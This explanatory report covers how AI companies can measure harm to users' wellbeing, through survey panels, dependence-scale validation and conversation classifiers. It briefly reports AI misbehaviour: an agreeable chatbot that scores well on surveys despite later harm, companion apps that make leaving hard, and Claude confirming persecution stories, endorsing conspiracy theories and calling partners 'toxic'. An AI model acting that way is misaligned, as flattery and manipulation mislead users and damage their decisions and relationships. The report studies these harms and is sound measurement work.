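Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant to Instagram, made the strongest case for asking about specific bad experiences. He helped design a 2021 survey that asked more than 230,000 Instagram users about the previous seven days. About one in eight respondents under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance that week. According to The Wall Street Journal, users were also 100 times more likely to report witnessing bullying than the company's published statistics suggested.

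Part of that gap exists because Meta, which owns Instagram, published the share of content views that showed rule-breaking bullying, while Béjar's survey counted people. If a user sees one bullying post among 2,000, it makes up 0.05% of their views, but they would still answer "yes" in the survey. The rest of the gap probably comes from unpleasant things that don't break any rule. AI companies face the same problem, because an assistant can follow its policy in every reply and still help to end a friendship.

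The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has used this approach from outside the companies. For its social media index, it asks a panel of US adults whether, in the past 28 days, they were negatively affected by something on a given platform, learned something useful there or connected with others. It asks everyone the same questions about every platform, so the public can compare the platforms.

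The center also has a survey on AI, but its questions were less specific. *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, on the psychoftech newsletter, describes the October 2023 round, with 9,936 US adults. Those who had used chatbots rated how useful and how harmful they found them, and explained why. Of these users, 83% found chatbots at least somewhat useful and 51% found them at least somewhat harmful. The main harms they mentioned were layoffs, cheating at school and wrong information. They were mostly giving an opinion about the technology, so the 51% is a poor measure of how many had been harmed by a chatbot themselves. Asking about chatbots in the wording of the social media index would have been more informative.

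### When to ask, and whom

People remember a session best right after it ends. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, amandango's proposal for publicly ranking AI products by their effects, suggests asking users then how the chat made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. The post calls this a "sweet spot" between what is easy to collect and what matters. That seems too generous, since the agreeable chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested would have done well on such questions despite its later effects. Questions asked right after a session are good for finding useless or upsetting chatbot responses, but poor for finding effects that build up over time.

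Weekly questions suit habits such as staying up too late, which people forget or play down within a month. Weekly is too often for the WHO-5, which covers the previous two weeks, so successive surveys would overlap. Monthly questions suit rarer events, such as quarrels and bad decisions, and leave time for consequences to show, though people will have forgotten minor incidents.

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) collected 290 accounts of psychological harm from people who had experienced mental health problems and had a bad experience with a chatbot. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and a year or more in 8%. About half interfered with daily life. The researchers recruited only people who had been harmed, so their figures don't measure how common harm is. But in 56% of the cases the person had been looking for advice,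 and in 40% they had been doing research. A team that surveys only the people who use its assistant for emotional support would miss many such cases.

People who have stopped using the product can explain why they left and how they have been since. Few will answer an email from an app they have abandoned, and those doing worst may be the least likely to. Still, a survey of current users can't replace their answers. Kirchner makes a similar point in *AI Use*, noting that the more than 80,000 interviews in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* were all with AI users.

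When a company surveys the same users over time, those who stop responding may have fared differently from those who continue. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, and 624 of them (28%) responded again in September.

A team should also choose users at random, rather than sessions. Suppose 90 users have two sessions a week each and ten users have 42. If a survey appears in random sessions, 70% of the invitations will go to those ten people. Choosing from a list of accounts gives them 10%, the same as their share of users. A team may want extra answers from heavy users, because problems could be more common among them, but it should give each of those answers less weight when it calculates the average.

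Who agrees to take part can also skew the results. In the Character.AI study, people with lower wellbeing were more likely to share their chat histories.

### A ten-question panel

A large general-purpose assistant could use a panel like this one. Nobody gets all ten questions at once.

| | Question | Purpose | Recall period | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did you get what you came for? | Usefulness | This conversation | 5,000 people a week |
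| 2 | How sure are you that the answer was right? | Trust compared with accuracy | This conversation | Those of the 5,000 whose answers an expert can check |
| 3 | Was your time with the assistant well spent? | Regret | 7 days | 2,000 people a week |
| 4 | On how many days did you use it for longer than you meant to? | Control | 7 days | The same 2,000 |
| 5 | Did you act on its advice and later wish you hadn't? | Bad decisions | 28 days | 10,000 people a month, plus 2,000 of the heaviest users |
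| 6 | Did using it lead to a quarrel or bad feeling with someone? | Harm to relationships | 28 days | The same 12,000 |
| 7 | Did you turn to it when you would otherwise have talked to someone you know? | Displacement | 28 days | The same 12,000 |
| 8 | How hard would you find a week without it? | Dependence | Now | The same 12,000 |
| 9 | How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? | General state | These days | A fixed group of 5,000, every three months |
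| 10 | How often have you felt lonely? | Social life | 28 days | The same 5,000 |

The monthly sample is large because the events are rare. If one user in 200 has had a quarrel, 10,000 answers will include about 50 such people, give or take 14 by chance. With 1,000 answers there would be about five, too few for the team to tell a real increase from chance. Average life satisfaction can be measured with fewer answers. With 5,000, it would be accurate to within about 0.06 points, assuming the usual standard deviation of around two points.

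Anyone who answers yes to questions 5, 6 or 7 gets a text box and a question about whether what they reported interfered with their daily life. Question 8 also needs a follow-up, because a programmer may find a week without the assistant very hard for reasons unrelated to attachment. Members of the fixed group keep getting questions 9 and 10 after they leave the product. A separate sample of people inactive for 30 days gets questions 5 to 7 by email, about their last month of use, with space to say why they stopped.

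Tom would answer the early questions favorably, because he gets what he comes for and thinks the time is well spent. His answer to question 4 might be five days out of seven, which would be the first sign of trouble. He would answer yes to question 7 if he thought of his brother. At question 9 he would rate his life five out of ten, as he did before he started, so the team would learn nothing from that answer alone.

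The list omits trust in other people because that trust changes too slowly to be worth one of the ten questions. For an assistant used mainly at work, a team could replace question 10 with one about whether users are still building their skills.

### Companion apps and teenagers

For an AI companion, the team could change question 2 to whether the companion made it hard to say goodbye, because few of a companion's answers are right or wrong. De Freitas and colleagues found that several popular apps make it hard. Question 1 would be about how the person feels compared with before the chat, and question 4 about how many nights they stayed up later than they meant to. For question 8, the team should use the whole emotional dependence scale, because attachment is the main risk and a single question measures it crudely. The fixed group should get the full loneliness scale and the questions about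 contact with family and friends.

The company should also present the survey on a separate screen, never through the companion in the chat. A user who is fond of a character may not want to hurt its feelings by admitting that the relationship is bad for them.

Teenagers need simpler wording and shorter recall periods, so seven days would be better than 28. Question 7 could mention a friend, a parent or a teacher. The WHO-5 is a better measure of their general state than life satisfaction. HBSC's *WHO-5 Well-being Index*, from an international study of schoolchildren's health, notes that it covers mood and energy without dwelling on symptoms. However, researchers have tested the index mostly on adults, and *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* starts from uncertainty about whether those results apply to adolescents.

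Teenagers can be hard to identify because some will have given a false age when they signed up. A survey through schools can reach them, including those who have stopped using the app. Parents may have to consent, but they shouldn't see the answers, because teenagers will answer differently if they can. The WHO-5 can also screen for depression, so before sending it out, a company has to decide what it will do when a 14-year-old scores as low as 12 out of 100.

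### Do surveys annoy or worry people?

Constant surveys irritate people, who then click anything to make them go away. A large product can easily avoid this. Apart from the fixed group, the panel needs about 40,000 answers a month, which takes 400,000 invitations if one person in ten replies. With 700 million users, the average person would get an invitation about every 146 years. A companion app with 50,000 users would have to send each of them eight a month, which is far too many. It should ask fewer questions, accept less precise results and let people opt out.

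A more serious worry is that the questions themselves might cause harm. Someone who has never thought of their chatbot use as a problem may start to wonder if it is one when a company asks whether they can stop. The risk is small for the WHO-5, which uses positive statements, but probably larger for questions about dependence and quarrels, which suggest that other people have these problems. Neutral wording helps, and so does asking first about what went well. A question may also do some good, for example if it makes someone notice that they haven't seen their friends for a month.

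Surveying the same people twice can distort the results. Between March and September, people in Anthropic's study became less likely to say that they controlled how much they used AI and that using it was a considered choice. Perhaps their habits had changed, or perhaps the March survey had made them pay more attention to their habits. To find out which, a team can randomly choose some people to answer only the second survey. If both groups give similar answers on that survey, the earlier questions probably did not cause the change.

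## How can a team tell whether its wellbeing questions work?

A question has validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability if people answer it consistently when nothing has changed. Psychologists check both in a fairly standard series of steps, and a product team can do most of them in a few months with a few hundred users. Question 8 of the panel, "How hard would you find a week without it?", is a good one to test because it is meant to detect dependence but could easily measure something else. Suppose people answer it on a scale from 0 (not hard at all) to 10 (extremely hard).

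### What people think the question means

Testing starts with interviews, because statistics can't fix a question that people misunderstand. In a cognitive interview, someone answers the question, says what it brought to mind and explains why they chose, for example, a 7 and not a 4. Ten or fifteen interviews will usually reveal the main problems. Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, might answer 3 because he is picturing a week's holiday. The team could then change the question to ask about "an ordinary week" and interview a few more people.

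Researchers sometimes skip these interviews. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, which used a Chinese version of a scale for AI dependence, acknowledges that the study included none and that good reliability can't make up for their absence.

Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version*, gave 387 people in Turkey the LLM-D12, a 12-item scale for dependency on language models. They dropped one item because answers to it had little to do with answers to the rest. The item combined three claims: that the user doesn't expect the model to understand them, doesn't share their feelings with it and uses it solely as a tool. It was also the only item where agreeing meant less dependency. The researchers suspect that the negative wording confused people, but also suggest that users may find it hard to separate a tool from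 a partner. Interviews could have shown which explanation was right.

### Agreement with a longer scale

Next, the team gives question 8 and a longer dependence scale to the same few hundred people. People who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. The correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores go together. It runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), or to −1 if one score falls as the other rises. An r of about 0.6 would be encouraging for a single question.

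The LLM-D12 is a reasonable benchmark because it measures two kinds of reliance separately. Six items cover instrumental dependency, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the model, and six cover relationship dependency, such as treating the model as a genuine companion.

Researchers usually report the reliability of such a scale as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the different items go together. For k items with an average correlation of r̄ between them, the standardised version is:

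α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

A longer scale can have a higher alpha even when its items are less closely correlated. Six items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.86, while twelve items with an average of 0.4 give 0.89. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern among 386 people in Spain. Alpha was 0.86 for the instrumental items, 0.85 for the relationship items and 0.89 for all twelve, although the twelve cover two different things. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing, or that it measures what it is meant to.

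The evidence that the LLM-D12 measures two kinds of dependency is fairly good. In Spain, a statistical model with two separate traits explained people's answers much better than a model with one. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues also found support for two traits, with alphas of 0.83 and 0.88 after they dropped the faulty item. *Development and validation of the German version*, with 402 users, also supports two traits. But the two-trait model fit the Spanish data imperfectly, scoring 0.10 on a common measure of misfit. Tran and colleagues had used 0.08 as their example of a poor fit when planning the study. They argue that this measure is too harsh on small models, and most of their other measures of fit were acceptable.

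### Scales borrowed from other problems

There are many alternatives to the LLM-D12, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use, five of which set out to validate a new scale. Many of the others reworded existing scales about smartphones, social media, computers or, in one case, fast food.

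The items in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* came from a smartphone addiction scale. One reads "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale takes its 11 items from the psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, used scales including the Affective Dependence Scale, which comes from research on human relationships. The researchers removed overlapping items and changed the wording of existing items only by adding "chatbot" after "AI".

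Dagnino and colleagues found three recurring weaknesses in this literature. Some scales combine different things in one score, such as finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT and thinking of it as an intimate friend. Some have misleading names, such as a "functional dependence" scale that mostly measures trust in the model's answers. And researchers reuse scales for purposes they weren't validated for, so "AI dependence" can mean different things in different studies.

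A more basic objection is that the scales treat ordinary heavy use as an illness. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, point out that at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" follow the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and that studies of chatbots hadn't provided it. Replacing "AI" with "my car" in the items illustrates the problem. People who aren't ill may still feel anxious without a car, and may have tried and failed to drive less, because they live far from a bus stop.

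Hill and Valentino-DeVries collected cases of people who came to serious harm, but nobody knows whether these scales would have identified them. Some researchers now interpret the scores more cautiously. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale as a degree of reliance, not evidence of addiction, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the scale has no clinical cut-off. A product team should be just as cautious. It can report that the average score has risen, but it has no basis for claiming that 4% of users are addicted. To find out about harm, it needs to ask separately about sleep, work and relationships.

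### Separation from other things

Question 8 should also be largely unrelated to things it isn't meant to measure, above all the assistant's usefulness. If it correlated at 0.60 with the instrumental half of the LLM-D12 and at 0.35 with the relationship half, it would mostly measure how much people rely on the assistant to get things done. This result is quite likely for a general-purpose assistant, and the team would then have to ask more directly about missing the assistant's company.

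Even a perfect question about attachment would have some link with reliance at work, because the two kinds of dependency had a correlation of about 0.57 in Spain. A scale that mixes the two is worse. Tran and colleagues point out that people who use a model heavily to save time could get the same score as people who use it to cope with loneliness.

### Stability, and what noise does to a correlation

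Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single question, so the team has to ask the same people again and check whether their answers agree. After one day people may remember what they said, and after three months their lives may have changed, so a week or two is a sensible gap. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues retested 55 people on the LLM-D12 after a week and found a correlation of 0.70. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.81. A product team could easily retest 500 people, which would narrow that range.

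Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker than they are, by an amount that a simple formula gives:

Observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose that loneliness and dependence have a true correlation of 0.30, and that the loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.7 and question 8 a reliability of 0.5. The team will see a correlation of about 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.18. It needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but almost 250 for a correlation of 0.18. A team that surveyed 85 people might miss the correlation and wrongly conclude that loneliness and dependence are unrelated.

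Noise also makes effects in A/B tests look smaller, because it widens the spread of scores. A true effect of 0.2 SD looks like 0.14 SD on a question with a reliability of 0.5. Asking each person twice and averaging the answers would increase the reliability to about 0.67.

The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to each other, which is often untrue of questionnaires. Someone who answers both scales on a bad day may exaggerate both their loneliness and their dependence, which can make the correlation between the two look stronger than it is.

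### Prediction of later outcomes

A good measure of dependence should predict how users fare later. The team could check whether people who answered 8 or more in March see less of their friends or sleep worse in June, after accounting for how they were doing in March. The Spanish and Turkish validation studies compared the LLM-D12 with measures of internet addiction and trust in the model that people completed at about the same time. They found the expected links, but didn't test whether scores predicted later problems.

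Questions that seem sensible can fail to predict whether users' wellbeing improves. For example, researchers found that people's mood after a session did not predict their gains in wellbeing over a month.

### Sensitivity to real change

To inform launch decisions, the questions must also get different answers when a new version affects people differently. Van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales*, using a journaling app in which a chatbot encourages people to write about their experiences. They randomly assigned 17 people to a version that ran on Claude 2.0 and 22 to one that ran on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each person had one session, averaging nine minutes, then rated on five-point scales how deeply they had reflected, how well they had recognised their feelings and how motivated they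 had been. Three more scales covered autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

The scales were reliable enough, with alphas from 0.78 to 0.87. The newer model scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on all six, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the abstract, Van der Maden and colleagues still present the result as showing that such scales can detect differences between versions. Their reason is that all six differences pointed the same way. This is weak evidence because the same 39 people filled in every scale, so a few cheerful people in one group could have raised all six averages.

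The study was too small. With groups of 17 and 22 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 SD. The reported effect for relatedness was 0.34 SD, and detecting an effect of that size with the same probability would take roughly 140 people in each group. Relatedness and emotional awareness also have identical averages and standard errors but very different test results, so some of these figures must be wrong. It therefore remains unknown whether these scales can distinguish one model from another. Even a clear result would have been about people's experience of one session, not their wellbeing.

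A better test would use a difference the team already knows exists. Van der Maden and colleagues plan to do this by comparing models that people are known to experience differently. For question 8, the team could compare people whose reliance on the assistant has changed with people whose reliance hasn't. It would ask everyone the question in March and June, and in June also ask whether they rely on the assistant more, less or about the same, and whether any change matters to them. Suppose the average score rises by 0.2 points among people who report no change, and by 1.1 points among people who rely on the assistant a little more and are bothered by this. The smallest change that matters to people is then about 0.9 points, the difference between the two increases.

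A team with many users needs such a figure, because almost any difference will be statistically significant. If 10,000 people try each version and the SD is 2.5 points, a gap of 0.07 points is significant, though it is less than a tenth of what people would care about. The team should also compare how many people in each group went up by, say, three points or more, as well as the averages. But it shouldn't use question 8 to decide that a particular user is in trouble, because with a reliability of 0.5, one person's answer can move by almost five points by chance.

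### Languages, ages and model versions

Two people who are equally dependent on an AI product should give the same answer to a question about dependence, whatever their language or age. Translators can remove obvious differences between language versions. For the Turkish version of the LLM-D12 dependence scale, two people translated the items independently, a third person who hadn't seen the original translated the agreed version back into English, and ten specialists compared the results.

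Finding the same two traits in both countries doesn't make the scores comparable. On the item about sharing details of one's private life, the average was 2.90 out of 6 in Spain and 2.38 in Turkey. This difference doesn't establish that Spaniards confide more in chatbots, because most of the Spanish participants were men and most of the Turkish ones were women, and people in one country may tick "agree" more readily. The participants were also young, with average ages of 28 and 25, and 97% of the Turkish group had at least a university education. Neither study shows how the scale works for retired people or 14-year-olds.

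New model versions cause a similar problem. If an assistant starts to handle people's email and travel bookings, a week without it becomes harder even for those who feel no attachment to it. The average answer to question 8 would rise, which could look like growing emotional dependence. To check, the team can give question 8 and the relationship half of the LLM-D12 to users of the old and new versions during the changeover. If users of the new version answer question 8 a point higher than users of the old version with the same relationship score, the extra point probably reflects convenience. The same comparison works for languages and age groups if they all interpret the LLM-D12's relationship questions the same way.

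### Memory and embarrassment

Even a well-tested question depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's own reports of their phone, social media and other digital use with logs. The correlation was only 0.38. The average reported figure was within 5% of the logged average in just three of 49 comparisons, and it was too high about as often as it was too low. Scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logs, at 0.25, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since they are supposed to measure harm rather than time spent.

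Users sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate their time on an app. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), about 60% of TikTok users put their time in roughly the right range, and almost all the others overestimated it.

The errors may also depend on how people feel. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' estimates of their use with logs. Their estimates for the past year had a small link with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but logged use had none. Perhaps unhappy teenagers remember spending more time on their phones than they did. In that case, a study without logs could find a link between use and distress partly because distress raises the estimates.

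A product team has usage logs, so it shouldn't ask people how much they use its assistant. With users' consent, it can link the logs to their survey answers. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, researchers showed users an optional 11-question pop-up survey and linked the answers to their accounts. But a company's logs cover only its own product. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 ChatGPT users also used another chatbot more than once a month. Logs also can't show whether someone stayed longer than they meant to.

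Embarrassment is harder to correct for. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. The true figure may be well below 90%, however, because students may overestimate their peers' use, as KQED points out.

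Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* raises the possibility that the bias goes the other way in workplaces where managers want everyone to use AI. On question 8, people are more likely to understate their dependence, perhaps especially if they use companion apps. The team can still compare two versions of the product fairly if users' embarrassment stays the same. But if newspapers start to mock people who love their chatbots, reported dependence may fall even though nobody has become less dependent.

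### People who don't answer

Non-response can distort survey results more than a badly worded question. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and 10% of them are in difficulty. Only 5% of those in difficulty answer the survey, compared with 20% of those who are doing fine. An update then makes things worse, and people in difficulty become even less likely to answer.

| | Before the update | After the update |
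|---|---|---|
| Users doing fine | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Answers from them | 1,800 (20%) | 1,700 (20%) |
| Users in difficulty | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Answers from them | 50 (5%) | 45 (3%) |
| True share in difficulty | 10% | 15% |
| Share in the survey | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The number of people in difficulty has risen by half, but the survey shows a slight improvement. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't fix this, because the same kinds of people would still be missing from the results.

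The size of the problem varies between studies. In *Parental Mental Health, Gender, and Lifestyle Effects*, a survey in northern Italy, parents reported significantly worse mental health in young people who had not filled in their own questionnaires than in those who had. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* followed up 767 ChatGPT users and found that the 425 who supplied more data had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but the study didn't compare the two groups' wellbeing, and all 767 had already taken part in an earlier stage.

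A team can compare people who answer its questions with people who don't, using what it knows about both, such as their age, their usage and whether they later quit. It can then give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. The Character.AI study did something similar for the 237 people who shared their chat histories, using a statistical model of who was likely to share. Such corrections can't help if two users look the same in the team's data and only the one who is doing well answers.

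The team would do better to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, with a phone call or a payment. In the example, 8,150 people didn't answer before the update, and 950 of them, or 11.7%, were in difficulty. If the team picked 400 of the 8,150 and all of them answered, it would find about 47 in difficulty and could work out that the true share among all users was close to 10%. Some people won't answer, but even a partial response from the group would show that 2.7% was much too low.

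Even then, most people in an acute crisis will be missing from the survey. A company shouldn't show a survey to someone who has just written about suicide, but it should at least count the people it leaves out for this reason. A program that reads conversations might find some people in crisis, though Low (2026) notes that researchers generally don't test such programs for the kinds of validity and reliability they expect of a questionnaire.

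## Can harm be measured from conversations, without asking users?

People in a crisis seldom fill in questionnaires, but many keep talking to their chatbot, and the company already has those conversations. The company can use a classifier to search them for signs of distress or attachment. It can also test a model before launch by giving it difficult conversations, some with simulated users, and grading the replies.

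### How OpenAI labels conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, introduced OpenAI's EmoClassifiers, which are probably the best-documented labels. Each of the 25 classifiers is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". For "Pet Name", for example, the model checks whether the assistant used a word such as "honey" or "sweetie".

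The model first answers five broad questions, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If the answer to any of them is yes, the model goes on to related, narrower questions. Of the 20 narrower questions, twelve concern the user's messages (do they prefer the chatbot to people for emotional discussions?), six concern the assistant's messages (does it make clingy demands?) and two concern an exchange between them (do they use a title such as "girlfriend"?). Most conversations have little emotional content and go no further than the broad questions, which saves a lot of computing. However, if the broad questions miss a case, the model never applies the narrower ones to it.

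Long conversations cause trouble, because a single positive message is normally enough to label the whole conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of messages. It will then wrongly label about 10% of conversations with ten messages, but 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional than other people even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues suggest a correction. If m of the N messages in a conversation are positive, the adjusted score is the chance of finding at least one positive message among K messages picked at random:

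Adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With K set to 10, one positive message among 100 gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. When the researchers applied this to conversations from their four-week trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed the same. For their study of ordinary ChatGPT use, the model read each conversation as a whole. This avoids adding up errors message by message, though a long conversation still contains more text that the model could misread.

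### A few users with most of the cues

For the study of ordinary use, which began in late 2024, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, all in Advanced Voice Mode, where people speak with ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the mode on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as "Pet Name", more than twice as often.

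The cues were very unevenly spread, even among power users. For each classifier, the researchers ranked about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most classifiers flagged the majority of these users rarely or never, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. They flagged the top tenth regularly, and a few users in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also had 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users answered much like the others, though they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority in either group felt this way. The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something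 real. But thinking of a chatbot as a friend isn't necessarily harmful, and the survey had no question about how people's lives were going.

To look for change over time, the researchers fitted a line to each person's daily share of conversations containing a given cue. For most people, the trend was flat or falling. It rose for a small group, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

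The causes of emotional cues are easy to get wrong. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. In the trial run with MIT, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that hearing a voice makes people more emotional.

### How many people show signs of serious distress?

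The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
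| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several kinds of sign. The suicide row's two figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

These are estimates of how many people show signs of trouble, not of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been unwell even if they had never used it, and some may have received good advice. The figures also cover only a single week. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year will still be 0.15% if they are always the same people, but nearly 8% if they are different people every week. The true share must lie between the two, and the difference matters to anyone planning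 how to help.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They did not rate whether users were ill, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of the estimates. The agreement is also only moderate, since two people who each approve half of the replies at random will agree 50% of the time. OpenAI gave no accuracy figure for its detection of users in distress and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

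OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced its earlier estimates of distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put its weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimates. If the shares haven't changed, 0.15% of weekly users is now at least 1.35 million people.

### Why rare problems are hard to count

Even a very good classifier makes more false alarms than correct detections when the problem is rare enough. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. Suppose 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are planning suicide, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

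| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged people, or 12%, are real cases. The share of users with a flag is 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. A team that knows how often its classifier is wrong can correct for this:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

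In the example, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 / 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The correction is exact here because the example supplies the true error rates. A real team has to estimate them, and small mistakes have large effects. If the team believes the specificity is 99% but it is really 98.9%, the corrected figure is 0.26% instead of 0.15%. If it is really 99.2%, the corrected figure is below zero. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the team would need people to check about 150,000 users who are not real cases.

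Checking the flagged users takes much less work. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 of the 11,335, they would find about 119 real cases, and the team could estimate that between roughly 1,120 and 1,580 of all flagged users were real cases. The classifier missed only 150 cases among almost 989,000 unflagged users, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find none. The team would have to look for missed cases another way, for example by checking whether the classifier had flagged people who later told the company about a crisis.

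A second classifier can also check the people the first one flagged. If it is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it will keep 1,215 of the real cases and only about 100 of the false alarms, so 92% of the remaining flags will be correct. But two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist's draft for a confession. For the EmoClassifiers, OpenAI instructs the model to ignore fiction that the user wants help with, but users don't always say that their text is fiction.

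False alarms can also hide a trend. If the true share doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the number of flagged people would rise from 11,335 to 12,670, an increase of just 12%. A team that watched only the number of flags might attribute the increase to chance or a slightly different mix of users.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false ones. But it doesn't explain whether its 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged or a figure corrected for detection errors. The estimates are useful as a rough guide. Even if they were double the true figures, hundreds of thousands of people would still be affected. But they aren't precise enough to show whether a new model has made things slightly better or worse.

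### Anthropic's search for lost judgement

Conversations are also worth searching for signs of harm other than illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Anthropic's search for Claude conversations that might distort what people believe, value or do.

The researchers used Clio, a tool in which a language model labels and summarises conversations so that people don't have to read them. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice to "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. These users kept returning for the next message, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. In other conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic".

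Severe cases were rare. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, distorted beliefs occurred in one conversation in 1,300 and distorted actions in one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. These rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of weekly users. Someone who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to appear in Anthropic's figures.

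Most of the cases show only a potential for harm, because the conversations rarely reveal what the user did next. A few users did report back. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These reports probably cover only a small part of the actual harm.

The rate of moderate or severe cases seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. However, the data came from conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a team could not have found these cases by looking for unhappy users.

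### Privacy

Labelling protects privacy better than having employees read people's conversations, but it limits what a company can learn. In the ChatGPT study, nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. The system kept only the labels, linked to an internal account number so that the researchers could follow people over time. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't detect dependence that developed over many chats.

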